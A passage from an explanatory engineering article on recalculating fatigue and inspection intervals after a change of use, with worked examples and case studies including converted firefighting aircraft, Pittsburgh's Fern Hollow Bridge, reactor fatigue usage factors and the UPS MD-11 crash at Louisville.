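Even so, the equivalent hours change how an older Lockheed analysis applies to the Walker aircraft. In 1978 Lockheed told the Air Force that 10% of C-130A centre wings would probably need major repair or replacement by 11,910 hours, and half of them by 19,384. The Walker aircraft had already passed 19,384 hours when it began fighting fires. The Air Force had refurbished its wings and centre section about 1,500 flight hours before retiring it, which may have undone some of the earlier damage. If we generously assume that this work made the wing as good as new, the wing had flown about 3,800 logged hours since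 then when it failed, well short of 11,910, but the equivalent of 14,700 with the F27's factor.

Lockheed's analysis was valid only if the aircraft's missions and annual flying hours did not change. Turning a transport into a firefighting aircraft broke that condition on the first day. Lockheed had stated the condition in writing, but nothing in the civilian approval required anyone to check it again.

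### When a damage rate factor misleads

A damage rate factor assumes that the new use applies the same kinds of stress to the same places, only more often or more severely. That may not be true of an aircraft with a large tank inside or underneath it. The weight of fuel in the wings acts against lift and partly relieves the bending at the wing roots, but retardant in the fuselage does not. Two aircraft of equal weight can therefore fly the same manoeuvre with identical accelerometer readings and have very different stresses in their wings.

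*Consolidation and Analysis of Loading Data in Firefighting Operations* describes the conversion of the de Havilland Dash 8, a propeller airliner. Engineers analysing the conversion found that a previously non-critical combination of loads had become critical, and that the aircraft would not have met its certification requirements under that combination. A factor based on acceleration alone would have missed the problem.

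According to the same report, operators had generally applied such factors to existing inspection lists without asking whether stress had increased in other places. Dividing every listed interval by five still leaves unlisted parts uninspected. The rivet holes in the Walker aircraft's wing illustrate this danger, although there is no evidence that the tank caused the crack to start there.

The factor also depends on how an operator flies. Rokhsaz and colleagues analysed recordings from over 4,000 hours of firefighting flights, in which more than 10,000 drops took less than 20 hours in total but included the most severe loads. An aircraft that works close to its base makes more drops per flight hour than one that flies far to each fire, so its true factor is probably higher. Counting drops as well as hours would be safer. Other parts need their own counts, since wear on the flaps, for example,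 depends on how often pilots extend them.

### Monitoring after the accidents

After the 2002 accidents, the Forest Service and the Department of the Interior stopped hiring C-130A and P4Y aircraft. In 2004 the NTSB urged them to base inspections on the original design, the service life already used, the loads from firefighting and all later flight hours. The Forest Service responded by requiring operators to fit digital recorders and share the data.

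Its 2015 guide requires more than a damage rate factor. An operator that offers a large firefighting aircraft needs two FAA-approved evaluations of fatigue and damage tolerance, one for the original use and one for firefighting. The second must cover the tank as well as the airframe and identify the loads inside the structure, which is the right response to the Dash 8 problem. If a manufacturer proposes a damage rate factor, the U.S. Forest Service decides whether it is good enough. The programme started with large aircraft, and the guide gave no completion dates for helicopters.

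Newer types have since replaced most of the old military aircraft. Rokhsaz and colleagues analysed more than 6,000 hours of flight data from 2014 to 2017 for sixteen of the replacements, eight BAe-146s and eight closely related RJ-85s. Vertical loads were still 100 to 1,000 times as frequent as on airliners in ordinary service, but the largest manoeuvre loads had become rarer. Loads of 1.5 g above level flight had been almost 10 times as frequent on the P3A, one of the older military types, as on the newer aircraft, and more than 100 times as frequent on the P2V.

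Drops remain the worst part of the flight. They took the newer aircraft past the 2.0 g limit for extended flaps many times, and reached as high as 2.4 g, the same load the NTSB estimated for the Walker accident. In some drops the load factor rose by 1.2 to 1.5 g. The sudden loss of weight explains only about 0.5 g of that rise, and Rokhsaz and colleagues suspect that the plume of retardant also contributes by changing the airflow around the aircraft.

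The C-130 is back in service in later versions. *Operational usage and flight loads analysis of C-130 aircraft* (Ali, 2021) examined 1,354 flights by four of these aircraft and found that crews largely stayed within the operating limits. Drops again produced the most frequent loads.

In *Flight Loads and Airframe Usage Analysis of Next-Generation Airtankers*, a companion report on the CL-415, Kliment and Rokhsaz (2026) analysed about 4,700 hours of flying by four of these amphibious aircraft, which scoop up water from lakes. Although the CL-415 was built for firefighting, its loads were larger and more frequent than those on the converted airliners. A single mission could include more than 20 drops, whereas most of the airliners' firefighting flights had only one. This difference is another reason not to apply one firefighting aircraft's damage rate factor to another.

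Both reports came out in 2026, although the airliner data end in 2017 and the CL-415 data in 2019. Operators and the Forest Service had access to the recordings in the meantime, so they did not have to wait for publication to adjust their inspections. But the spectra describe flying from several years ago, so someone still has to check that crews fly the same way now.

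## Recalculating strength and fatigue life

Once engineers have a load spectrum for the new use, they can calculate whether the component is strong enough and how long it will last. They normally check static strength first, because a part that cannot carry its heaviest single load needs no fatigue calculation.

### Rating a bridge for heavier trucks

Bridge engineers express static strength as a load rating, which compares the traffic a bridge can carry with the traffic it has to carry. According to AISC, the American Institute of Steel Construction, they work from the as-built plans and add what the latest inspection found. ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2014), an article in a bridge industry magazine, gives the standard formula for the rating factor (RF):

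RF = (C − γDC × DC − γDW × DW ± γP × P) ÷ (γLL × (LL + IM))

The formula divides the capacity that remains after the permanent loads by the effect of the vehicle. A bridge passes if the result is at least 1. The values below are for a hypothetical beam, with bending effects in kilonewton-metres.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Capacity, the most bending the beam can bear | 3,000 |
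| DC | Bending from the weight of the structure | 800 |
| DW | Bending from the road surface and utilities such as pipes | 200 |
| P | Bending from other permanent loads | 0 |
| LL + IM | Bending from the vehicle, plus an allowance for its bouncing | 1,000 |
| γ | Load factors, which enlarge each load to cover uncertainty about it | 1.25 for DC, 1.5 for DW, 1.4 for the vehicle |

The permanent loads take up 1.25 × 800 + 1.5 × 200 = 1,300, which leaves 1,700 for traffic. The vehicle needs 1.4 × 1,000 = 1,400, so the rating factor is 1.21. The Florida Department of Transportation's *Load Rating Manual* (2017) multiplies this factor by the vehicle's weight to get a rating in tons. For a 36-tonne truck, the beam's rating is about 44 tonnes.

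Now suppose hauliers want to use 45-tonne trucks with the same axle spacing. The bending from the vehicle rises by a quarter to 1,250, and the rating factor falls to 1,700 ÷ 1,750 = 0.97. AISC recommends posting a weight limit on a bridge that cannot carry legal loads, or rehabilitating or replacing it. A 45-tonne truck with its axles further apart might still pass, because it would spread its weight over more of the span.

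The rating can also fall while the trucks stay the same. If road crews double the thickness of the surface, the permanent loads take up another 300 of the beam's capacity, and the rating factor for the original truck drops to 1. Corrosion that removes 10% of the beam's capacity has the same effect, because the beam still has to carry its own weight and the whole loss comes out of the capacity left for traffic. With both changes, the factor is 0.79.

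### The Fern Hollow Bridge

Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge had both problems when it collapsed on 28 January 2022. According to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, the city posted a 26-ton weight limit in 2014, but the proper rating was three tons by the time of the collapse. If that is right, the true rating factor for a 26-ton truck was about 0.12.

The NTSB found three errors in the calculation. The asphalt was nearly twice as thick as recorded in the inspection reports. The engineers had used the wrong value for how firmly the ends of a bridge leg are held, which affects how easily the leg buckles. They had also left out the local loss of metal on the southwest leg. The NTSB concluded that a calculation without these errors would have led the city to close the bridge.

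The NTSB's computer model showed that some errors were more serious than others. With the steel at its full original thickness, the modelled bridge could carry the vehicles that were on it that morning, even with twice the asphalt. When the investigators also added the corrosion, it could not carry the posted limit of 26 tons. The decisive weakness was a corroded plate near the foot of the southwest leg. Welds that did not match the plans made little difference.

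Inspectors had already recorded large holes in that leg, so the calculation failed because it left out information the owner already had. A general review of procedures did not reveal this, and Pennsylvania was rated compliant for its load rating procedures in each of the four review years up to March 2021. The state also re-inspects about 220 of its at least 30,000 bridges each year as a quality check, but at that rate it would take well over a century to re-inspect them all.

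### The stress-life curve

Fatigue calculations start from tests in which engineers load many specimens repeatedly, each at a different stress, until they crack or break. Plotting stress against the number of cycles gives a stress-life curve, also called an S-N curve. Over much of its length, a simple formula describes it:

N = A ÷ S^m

N is the number of cycles to failure, and S is the stress range, the difference between the highest and lowest stress in a cycle. A and m are constants that engineers fit to the test results. The exponent m is often about 3 for welded steel joints and higher for smooth machined parts.

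The exponent makes fatigue life very sensitive to stress. If the stress range rises by 10%, life falls to 1 ÷ 1.1³, or 75% of its former value, when m is 3, and to 62% when m is 5. The bridge beam above would still have passed its strength check with 10% more vehicle load, because its rating factor would have fallen only from 1.21 to 1.10. For the same reason that a small rise in stress shortens life so much, an analyst who slightly underestimates the stress can greatly overestimate the life.

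Laboratory specimens are small, smooth and dry, so designers do not use the average test curve directly. The NRC's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Effects of Light-Water Reactor Coolant Environments* (2014), a draft guide, describes how the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) made its design curves for nuclear components in the late 1960s and early 1970s. ASME applied margins of 2 on stress and 20 on the number of cycles to cover differences in material, size and surface finish, as well as scatter in the results. Designers divide the average test life by the margin on cycles, as they do with the scatter factor in the safe-life method.

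### Adding up damage from different loads

A stress-life curve applies to cycles of one size, but a load spectrum contains many sizes. Engineers usually combine them with Miner's sum:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

Here n is the number of cycles the part has had at each stress range, and N is the number that would cause failure at that range alone. Each fraction n/N is the share of the part's life used at that range, and the calculation predicts failure when their sum, D, reaches 1. The table applies the sum to a hypothetical steel joint with m = 3.

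| Stress range (N/mm²) | Cycles to failure, N | Cycles per year, n | Damage per year, n/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8,000,000 | 40,000 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 125,000 | 250 | 0.002 |
| Total | | 45,250 | 0.012 |

At a damage of 0.012 a year, the joint lasts about 83 years. Suppose that after 30 years the owner adopts a new use that raises every stress range by 10%. The joint has accumulated damage of 0.36 by then, and 0.64 remains. The new use does 1.33 times as much damage per year, or 0.016, so the joint has 40 years left instead of 53. If both uses involve the same number of hours a year, 1.33 is also the damage rate factor.

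Nothing the owner does later removes past damage from the sum. Returning the component to its old use would only slow further damage.

### The growth of a crack

Miner's sum gives no crack size, so it cannot tell an inspector what to look for. Damage tolerance calculations need a growth rate, which engineers usually obtain from the Paris law:

da/dN = B × (ΔK)^m, where ΔK = Y × Δσ × √(πa)

The left side is the growth in crack length a per cycle. B and m are material constants. This m comes from crack growth tests and may differ from the m of a stress-life curve. ΔK is the stress intensity range, which measures how severely each cycle loads the metal at the crack tip. It depends on the stress range Δσ, the crack length and a factor Y for the shape of the part and the crack. Under the same load, a longer crack has a larger ΔK, so it grows faster.

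Adding up this growth from a starting length a₀ to a final length a₁ gives the number of cycles available. If m is 3 and Y stays constant, the result is:

N = 2 ÷ (B × (Y × Δσ × √π)³) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁)

The stress range again appears to the power m, so 10% more stress still cuts the life to 75%. The last bracket shows how the life depends on the size of the crack. Suppose a crack takes 800,000 cycles to grow from 1 mm to 25 mm, including 500,000 to grow from 1 mm to 4 mm. If the starting crack is already 4 mm long because inspectors missed it earlier, the part has only 300,000 cycles left.

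The final crack length affects fatigue life much less than the starting crack length or the stress does. Higher peak loads might reduce the largest tolerable crack from 25 mm to 16 mm, but that shortens the life by only 50,000 cycles. An analyst who wants a more reliable estimate should therefore spend more effort on the starting crack and the stress than on the exact final length.

The FAA expects manufacturers to run crack growth tests to get the data for such calculations. It lets them use average material properties if these account for measurable effects of the environment. The calculated life is therefore closer to a middle estimate than to a worst case, which is one reason to schedule more than one inspection within that life.

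### Adding the effect of reactor water

Nuclear engineers call Miner's sum the cumulative usage factor and set its limit at 1. EPRI's *X.M1 Fatigue Monitoring*, which reproduces an NRC programme for ageing plants, assumes that a crack starts when the factor reaches 1, so a component at the limit may still have considerable life left.

ASME's curves came from tests in air at room temperature, while many reactor parts spend their lives in hot water. Its code told designers to allow separately for corrosive surroundings, but its authors did not have enough data to say by how much. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory later worked out a correction, the environmental factor Fen:

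Fen = fatigue life in air at room temperature ÷ fatigue life in reactor water at operating temperature

The engineer multiplies the usage factor by Fen, which depends on the temperature, how quickly the metal stretches, the oxygen in the water and, for some steels, the sulphur content. The correction is unnecessary for very small strains. Chopra and Stevens (2018) found in *Effect of LWR Water Environments on the Fatigue Life of Reactor Materials* that under certain conditions water can shorten fatigue life by a factor of about 3 for nickel alloys, 12 for stainless steels and 17 for carbon and low-alloy steels.

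A hypothetical pipe nozzle has a usage factor of 0.4 over its original 40 years. If the plant runs for 60 years with the same number of start-ups and shutdowns a year, the factor becomes 0.4 × 60/40 = 0.6, which is below the limit of 1. An illustrative Fen of 2.5 raises it to 1.5, which is over the limit. With that Fen, the factor reaches 1 in year 40, when the original licence ends.

The NRC did not require existing plants to make this correction for their first 40 years of operation. It judged that other parts of their calculations, such as the assumed stress and loading rates, were pessimistic enough to compensate. But its analysis indicated that pipe leaks could become more frequent as plants kept running, so it asked owners seeking longer licences to account for the water's effects. The final version of its guidance is *Guidelines for Evaluating the Effects of Light-Water Reactor Water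 Environments* (2018).

### What an analyst can do about a result above 1

A nozzle with a usage factor of 1.5 does not necessarily have to be scrapped. US rules let the owner of an ageing plant show that the old analysis remains valid, extend it to the end of the new period, or manage the ageing during that period. The first two options are unavailable while the usage factor is 1.5. The remedies listed in EPRI's text are a more rigorous analysis, repair, replacement, or a flaw tolerance analysis with inspections. The NRC (2025) published a later revision of the same monitoring guidance in July 2025.

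A more rigorous analysis is usually the cheapest remedy to try first. Designers often assumed more start-ups and shutdowns than plants actually have. If records show that the hypothetical nozzle will have only 60% of the assumed number over 60 years, its usage factor falls from 0.6 to 0.36 in air and to 0.9 in water. If the water was also cooler than assumed during most of these events, Fen might be 2.0 instead of 2.5, which would lower the usage factor in water to 0.72.

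The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to the Subsequent License Renewal of Dresden* (2025) describes how the owner of the Dresden nuclear plant in Illinois used this approach in applying to run its two reactors for 80 years. The owner first screened many locations with deliberately severe assumptions, including the highest temperature in each zone, the most damaging rate of stretching and twice the number of cycles in the 40-year design. Where the result was too pessimistic, the owner then used cycles projected from the plant's records and the temperatures of individual events. The result for the most heavily used part, a feedwater nozzle, was below 0.5, but the owner will still keep inspecting it.

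Some components need less work. Dresden's owner clamped part of a reactor's internal pump assembly in 2003, after finding a crack. The clamp had a usage factor of 0.04 over 40 years, so the owner multiplied by 50/40 to get 0.05 for service until 2053. This was so far below the limit that a more precise calculation would have had little value.

The projected number of cycles deserves more scrutiny because it depends on a forecast. Dresden's owner weighted the rate over the past ten years by 0.75 and the rate since the plant opened by 0.25, on the grounds that disruptive events had become rarer. If an event happened 100 times in 50 years but only 10 times in the last ten, this method projects 1.25 events a year, or about 38 over the next 30 years. The owner of V.C. Summer, a plant in South Carolina, used the rate over the plant's whole life, which would project 60. The NRC accepted both methods.

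Dresden's choice is reasonable as long as the plant keeps running as steadily as it has recently. If it shut down more often, the forecast would be too low. The owner therefore has to keep counting the actual events and correct the analysis, or repair or replace parts, before any usage factor exceeds 1. Without that count, the refined result would be harder to defend than the original pessimistic one.

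Replacing the nozzle costs more but gives a more straightforward answer. A new nozzle fitted in year 40 would accumulate fatigue usage of 0.025 a year, including the effect of water, and reach only 0.5 by year 60.

The remaining remedy, flaw tolerance analysis, applies the damage tolerance method, in which the analyst assumes a crack, calculates its growth and sets the inspection interval from the result. V.C. Summer's owner did this for a weld on the surge line, a pipe that connects the pressuriser to the reactor's cooling circuit. The calculation supported an inspection interval of 48 years. The owner will examine the weld with ultrasound in 2041, a year before the plant's proposed 20-year extension begins. Because the calculated interval is much longer than the extension, the owner will rely heavily on that examination, although the weld may also be selected for others.

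### Where the calculations can mislead

Miner's sum does not depend on the order of the loads, but the fatigue life of real metal does. One heavy load can leave the metal around a crack tip in compression, which slows the crack's growth for a while. In an uncracked part, early heavy loads can start a crack that later small loads would never have started. Test pieces under varying loads have therefore broken at sums both well below and well above 1.

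The order of loads is a particular problem after a change of use. An analyst may have adjusted a crack growth model to match tests that included occasional heavy loads, which slow later crack growth. If the component moves to a milder job without those loads, cracks may grow faster than the model predicts. The FAA lists load sequence among the complications that manufacturers should address by using service experience when they set inspections.

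Fatigue results also vary widely between apparently identical specimens. The NRC wants design curves that give 95% confidence that at least 95% of laboratory specimens will outlast the prediction. A usage factor of 1 is therefore a cautious limit for any one spot, and a crack that does start takes further time to grow into a leak. But the criterion still allows some specimens to crack early, and a plant has many welds and nozzles, so a usage factor of 0.9 does not prove that none of them will crack.

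The Argonne researchers' statistical analysis suggested that ASME's margin of 20 on life was larger than this criterion required and that 10 to 12 would be enough. The NRC accepted curves with a margin of 12. By itself, that change could cut a usage factor of 1.5 to 0.9 where the margin on life governs, so the hypothetical nozzle could pass with no change in the metal or its use. The reduction is defensible because the researchers had more test data and now accounted for the effect of water separately. An owner who took the smaller margin but left out the water factor would be reducing the actual safety margin.

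Every refinement carries the same danger, because an analyst under pressure to get the result below 1 may look only for assumptions that are too severe and stop as soon as the result passes. A fair review would also look for assumptions that are too mild, such as the asphalt thickness assumed at Fern Hollow.

A simplified calculation can underestimate fatigue even when its users believe it is conservative. The NRC (2008) reported that some reactor owners had taken a short cut in calculating fatigue from start-ups and shutdowns. The full method uses six components of stress at each point, three direct and three shear, and the short cut replaced these with a simplified version. A detailed check of one reactor's feedwater nozzle showed that the short cut was not conservative enough in part of the nozzle. The nozzle's fatigue usage was still acceptable, but a component closer to the limit might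 have wrongly passed. The NRC's monitoring programme now recommends a confirmatory analysis wherever an owner uses such a method.

Crack growth calculations have had a similar problem. The nuclear industry's flaw tolerance method assumed by default that a crack was six times as long as it was deep. Cracks from repeated heating and cooling were often longer relative to their depth, because several small cracks can join up. The default could therefore set inspections of these cracks too far apart.

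A more accurate calculation does not help if the analyst has left out the relevant failure mode. When owners raised the power of some reactors, for example, steam dryers cracked from vibrations that the original analyses had not predicted. At the Fern Hollow Bridge, the NTSB found cracks in the welds at the tops of the legs, but none showed signs of fatigue. The steel had corroded where water and debris collected, and a fatigue calculation that assumed uncorroded steel could have predicted many more years of service.

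## Finding damage and resetting inspection intervals

An inspection can reveal damage that an analyst left out of the calculation, such as the corrosion in the Fern Hollow Bridge's leg. It also supplies the starting crack length for the crack-growth calculation. But every inspection method misses some cracks, so engineers have to know the largest crack an inspection could miss before they can decide how often to inspect.

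### Five ways of looking for cracks

The most common method is visual inspection. A mechanic with a torch and a mirror can cover a large area quickly and may notice unexpected damage, such as a missing bolt. But small cracks are easy to miss, and other parts can hide large ones, as metal sheets did on the two C-130A firefighting aircraft.

Dye penetrant makes surface cracks easier to see. The inspector cleans the part, spreads a coloured or fluorescent liquid over it, waits for the liquid to seep into any cracks and wipes off the excess. A white powder then draws out the trapped liquid, so a hairline crack appears as a bright line. The method cannot find cracks that do not reach the surface, and it may miss cracks that are filled with dirt or squeezed shut by compression.

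In eddy current inspection, the inspector moves a coil carrying an alternating current over the metal, which induces small circular currents inside it. A crack diverts these currents, which changes the signal from the coil. The method works through paint and can find cracks beside a rivet hole long before they are visible. It is less effective at finding deep cracks. Cutting the frequency to a hundredth lets the currents reach about ten times deeper, but small cracks then affect the signal less. Edges, rivets and a tilted probe can also produce signals that look like cracks.

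Ultrasonic inspection suits thick parts and deep cracks. A probe sends pulses of high-frequency sound into the metal and picks up the echoes. Sound travels through steel at roughly 5,900 metres per second, so an echo that returns after 10 microseconds comes from a depth of about 30 mm. A crack lying edge-on to the beam reflects little sound, and an air gap between two plates blocks the sound from reaching the second plate.

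The fifth method, acoustic emission, detects the bursts of sound that a crack gives off as it grows. Sensors fixed to the part pick up each burst, and engineers locate its source from the differences in arrival time. A few sensors can cover a whole storage tank. But a crack that does not grow during the test is silent, and many metals stay quiet until the load exceeds the highest they have previously carried. Testers therefore often raise the pressure slightly above its usual maximum. They also need another method afterwards to measure the crack, because the sound does not reliably indicate its size.

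### Measuring the probability of detection

The probability of detection is the chance that an inspection method finds a crack of a given size. To measure it, engineers grow fatigue cracks of known lengths in specimens that resemble the real part and mix them with uncracked specimens. Several inspectors then examine all of them without knowing which are which. The engineers record each crack as a hit or a miss and fit a curve to the results, often of this form:

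POD(a) = 1 ÷ (1 + (a₅₀/a)^k)

Here a is the crack length, a₅₀ is the length that inspectors find half the time, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. For a hypothetical method with a₅₀ = 2 mm and k = 3.17, the results are:

| Crack length | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 10% |
| 2 mm | 50% |
| 4 mm | 90% |
| 8 mm | 99% |

Engineers usually take the 90% length, here 4 mm, as the detectable size. Using the smallest crack found in the trial instead would be dangerous. The crack in the previous section's growth calculation took 800,000 cycles to grow from 1 mm to its critical length of 25 mm, but only 300,000 to grow from 4 mm. An analyst who assumed that inspectors would find it at 1 mm might halve the 800,000 cycles and set an interval of 400,000. A crack that reached 4 mm just after one inspection would then break the part 100,000 cycles before the next.

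The number of specimens limits what engineers can conclude from a trial. If inspectors find all 29 of 29 cracks of one size, engineers can claim at least a 90% probability of detection with 95% confidence, because a method that detected exactly 90% of such cracks would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ = 0.047). If inspectors miss even one of the 29, the result no longer supports that claim.

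Testing the uncracked specimens shows how often inspectors report cracks that aren't there. If they do so at 1% of sound rivet holes, then in a wing with 1,000 holes and one real crack, they will report about ten false cracks as well as the real one. A mechanic who has investigated several false alarms may start to dismiss reported cracks. Trials also tend to overstate how well a method works, because inspectors who know they are in a trial expect to find cracks. A mechanic who has examined the same joint for ten years without finding one, perhaps in a cold hangar at night, may do worse.

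### From crack growth to an interval

To set an inspection interval, engineers divide the time a crack takes to grow from detectable to critical size by the number of inspections they want during that growth. If growth takes 12,000 flights and they want two inspections, the interval is 6,000 flights. In the worst case, a crack becomes detectable just after an inspection. The next inspection can find it about halfway through its growth, and the one after that comes just before it reaches critical size. A shorter interval, such as 4,000 flights, leaves more room for a delay.

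Suppose a new use triples the damage rate, so the damage rate factor is 3. A crack then grows from detectable to critical size in 4,000 flights, and the inspection interval has to fall to 2,000. If the operator keeps the old interval of 6,000, a crack that becomes detectable just after one inspection can break the part 2,000 flights before the next. If cracks become detectable at random times, each has a one-in-three chance of reaching critical size before the next inspection.

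The first inspection after the change needs its own calculation. If the operator last inspected the part 3,000 flights before the change, half of the old 6,000-flight interval has been used. The remaining half is equivalent to 1,000 flights of the new use, so the inspection is due after 1,000 flights rather than the full new interval of 2,000. If the new use also brings higher peak loads, dividing by the damage rate factor gives an interval that is too long, because the part then breaks at a shorter crack length.

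Conversions can lead to much larger cuts. For Boeing 767s that Israel Aerospace Industries had converted into freighters, the FAA proposed multiplying repeat inspection intervals by 0.10, which would reduce a 6,000-flight interval to 600. In comments included in the directive (FAA, 2026), Israel's aviation authority accepted that the initial inspection times matched the converter's analysis, but considered the source of the 0.10 unclear and the figure very conservative. An operator needs to know how such a factor was calculated to judge whether it suits its own flying.

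An inspection interval can also be too long even when operating conditions haven't changed. In February 2021 a fan blade broke in an engine of a United Airlines Boeing 777 over the Denver suburbs. Air Freight News reported that the blade had made 2,979 cycles since its last inspection, less than half the 6,500 the FAA allowed between inspections. Either the inspectors had missed a crack or one had grown from undetectable to critical in that time. Both are reasons to inspect more often, and a missed crack is also a reason to change the inspection method.

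### What repeated inspections add

If each inspection finds 90% of cracks and the misses are independent, two inspections miss 1 crack in 100 and three miss 1 in 1,000. Cracks also become easier to detect as they grow. With inspections every 150,000 cycles, the 4 mm crack above would be about 8 mm long at the next inspection, and the probability of detecting it would be 99%.

However, misses are often not independent. A sheet covering the crack, a wrongly adjusted instrument or a procedure that sends the mechanic to the wrong spot may cause a miss at one inspection and again at the next. Suppose that 5% of cracks are in places the method cannot reach and that inspectors find just under 95% of the rest. The average detection rate is still 90%, and a trial that reported only the average would not show that some cracks are out of reach. But two inspections would now miss about 5.3% of cracks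 and three would miss 5.0%, and further inspections would still miss the 5% that the method cannot reach.

Engineers who halve an inspection interval after a change of use should ask what the existing inspections cannot find. Changing the method, inspecting the part from the other side or occasionally taking the joint apart can reveal damage that repeating the same check would miss. A second inspector helps if the first was careless, but not if both follow a procedure that omits the cracked area.

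### Sensors that stay on the structure

Structural health monitoring uses permanently fitted sensors, which can check places that mechanics would otherwise have to dismantle the structure to reach. One type is a thin strip with fine channels on its underside, glued over a spot where engineers expect cracks. A pump removes the air from some of the channels, and a crack that opens beneath them lets air leak in. Another type uses small discs that send ultrasonic waves along a panel. Engineers compare the waves with a recording made when the panel was undamaged.

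If a new use cuts an interval from 6,000 flights to 2,000, such sensors make the extra inspections affordable, because plugging in an instrument is far cheaper than removing an engine each time. But a strip finds only the cracks beneath it, so engineers must already know where to put it. Temperature changes can alter the ultrasonic waves as much as a small crack does, and the glue or wiring may fail before the structure does.

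Frequent readings do not make misses independent either. A badly bonded sensor that misses a crack today will probably miss it tomorrow, so a thousand readings from it do not give a thousand independent chances to find the crack. For the same reason, a trial needs many sensors and many cracks to establish a probability of detection.

### Test specimens inside reactor vessels

Some damage does not produce cracks. Neutrons from a reactor's core gradually make the steel of its pressure vessel more brittle, which ultrasonic inspectors would not see. This reduces the length of crack that the vessel can tolerate. At a given stress, this critical length is proportional to the square of the steel's toughness, its resistance to the spread of a crack. If toughness falls by 30%, the critical length falls by about half, even if no crack has grown.

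Plant owners track neutron damage to a reactor vessel with specimens of the vessel's own steel, which they place in capsules between the core and the vessel wall. They periodically remove a capsule and send the specimens to a laboratory, where technicians break notched bars with a swinging pendulum at a range of temperatures. The energy the bars absorb shows the temperature below which the steel becomes brittle. That temperature rises as neutron damage accumulates, so owners have to adjust the pressure limits for start-up and shutdown.

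The capsules are nearer the core than the wall is, so their specimens age faster. If a capsule receives neutrons at three times the rate of the wall, its specimens show after 20 years what the wall will be like after 60. If the owner raises the reactor's power after year 20 and the wall then receives neutrons 20% faster, the wall will reach the tested exposure after another 33 years instead of 40, in year 53. To run the plant for 60 years, the owner would then need results from a capsule with more exposure.

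This is one of the few methods that can show the effects of ageing before the component has aged. It is still an approximation, because steel irradiated quickly with neutrons may not become brittle in quite the same way as steel irradiated slowly. The number of capsules is also limited, and the specimens chosen decades ago did not always include the weld that later proved most vulnerable.

### The MD-11 crash at Louisville

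Engineers can also set a poor interval because they misjudge how one broken part will affect its neighbours. On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 freighter tore off the wing during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft crashed into buildings beyond the runway, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. The NTSB has not linked the accident to a change in how UPS used the aircraft. The case is relevant here because evidence about a part had built up for 23 years while the time allowed before its first detailed inspection grew longer.

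A pylon holds each engine under the wing. At its rear mount, two metal loops called lugs, side by side, share a spherical bearing, and a bolt through the bearing attaches them to the wing. Investigators found fatigue cracks in both lugs, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. They later examined the race, the steel ring around the bearing's ball. It had broken in two along a groove on its inner surface, and the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* attributes about 75% of that fracture surface to fatigue.

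The aircraft had flown 92,992 hours and made 21,043 cycles, each a take-off and landing. The preliminary report gives the state of its maintenance:

| Task | When due | Position at the accident |
|---|---|---|
| General and detailed visual inspections of the rear mount | Every 72 months | Last done 28 October 2021 |
| Lubrication of the pylon bearings | Every 24 months or 4,800 hours | Last done 18 October 2025 |
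| Special detailed inspection of the lugs | 29,200 cycles | Not yet done |
| Special detailed inspection of the wing fitting | 28,000 cycles | Not yet done |

None of these tasks was overdue. Mechanics had lubricated the pylon bearings 17 days before the crash, but UPS could have flown the aircraft for another 8,157 cycles before anyone had to examine the lugs with specialised equipment.

### Ten earlier failures

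Boeing, which took over the MD-11's maker in 1997, first heard of a broken bearing race in 2002, on an aircraft that also had a bent lug. In September 2007 a maintenance company found another broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 cycles. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports that Boeing's safety board reviewed the 2007 case and decided it was not a safety issue. Boeing reasoned that a broken bearing would not make the lug joint fail, that the lug crack would hardly grow and that one lug would hold if the other broke.

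The second lug counted as a backup in the last argument, but both lugs depended on the same bearing. A broken race can change how the load spreads across them, so the fault that cracks one lug can also damage the other.

Boeing also relied on visual inspections. It told the FAA that mechanics did a general inspection and a detailed inspection every 60 months each, staggered so that someone would look at the mount every 30 months. UPS scheduled both at 72-month intervals, and the NTSB gives the same date for the last of each. The gap between inspections on the accident aircraft was therefore more than twice the 30 months Boeing described. A 30-month schedule would have required another inspection by April 2024.

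Even that inspection might not have found anything. In a 2011 service letter to operators, Boeing described four earlier failures and said mechanics could recognise one when pieces of the race stuck out beyond the lugs. A crack still growing through the race is not visible, so a visual inspection is useful only after the race has broken and moved, and before the lugs give way. Boeing and the FAA needed to estimate the time between those two events to judge whether an interval of 30, 60 or 72 months was safe, but Boeing had ruled out lug failure.

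The letter also did not make the new check compulsory. Boeing recommended replacing unserviceable bearings with a redesigned one that had no groove, but it still allowed the old design and wrote that a failure would not endanger flight. UPS decided that it did not need to act. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (Funk, 2026) reports that UPS told investigators Boeing had added the check to its maintenance manual but not to the FAA-approved maintenance schedule. A manager at the company that inspected the aircraft said UPS had asked mechanics to check only for corrosion. UPS had reason to trust Boeing's assessment, but the letter had also described what a broken race looked like.

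Investigators eventually counted ten earlier failures. Operators had reported seven of them to Boeing and four to the FAA, but only two to both and one to neither, so few people could have seen the pattern. When UPS checked its 26 MD-11s after the crash, it found broken races on three more.

### A later first inspection

In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to postpone the first special inspection of the lugs from 19,900 cycles to 29,260 (29,200 according to the NTSB). Boeing based the request on a fatigue life calculation that used data from the original certification, and the FAA approved the request. AVweb's *Guest Post*, by a former Boeing safety engineer, lists five bearing failures before the request, at 8,515, 8,663, 6,058, 11,172 and 13,650 cycles, all well below the original threshold.

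The accident aircraft crashed at 21,043 cycles, 1,143 past the original threshold of 19,900, so the original rule would have required an inspection. Whether that inspection would have prevented the accident depends on how long the lug cracks were by then, which the NTSB has not published. Restoring the original threshold would not have been enough, because it was too late for some aircraft. In 2007, a lug cracked at less than a third of that many cycles.

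The calculation also covered only lugs around a sound bearing, so the fatigue life it gave does not apply once the bearing has broken and the load has shifted. Certification engineers had classed the lugs, but not the bearing, as a principal structural element, a part whose fatigue failure could be catastrophic. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports that an FAA witness at the NTSB's hearing in May 2026 said the bearing should have been classed that way too, because its failure could weaken the lugs.

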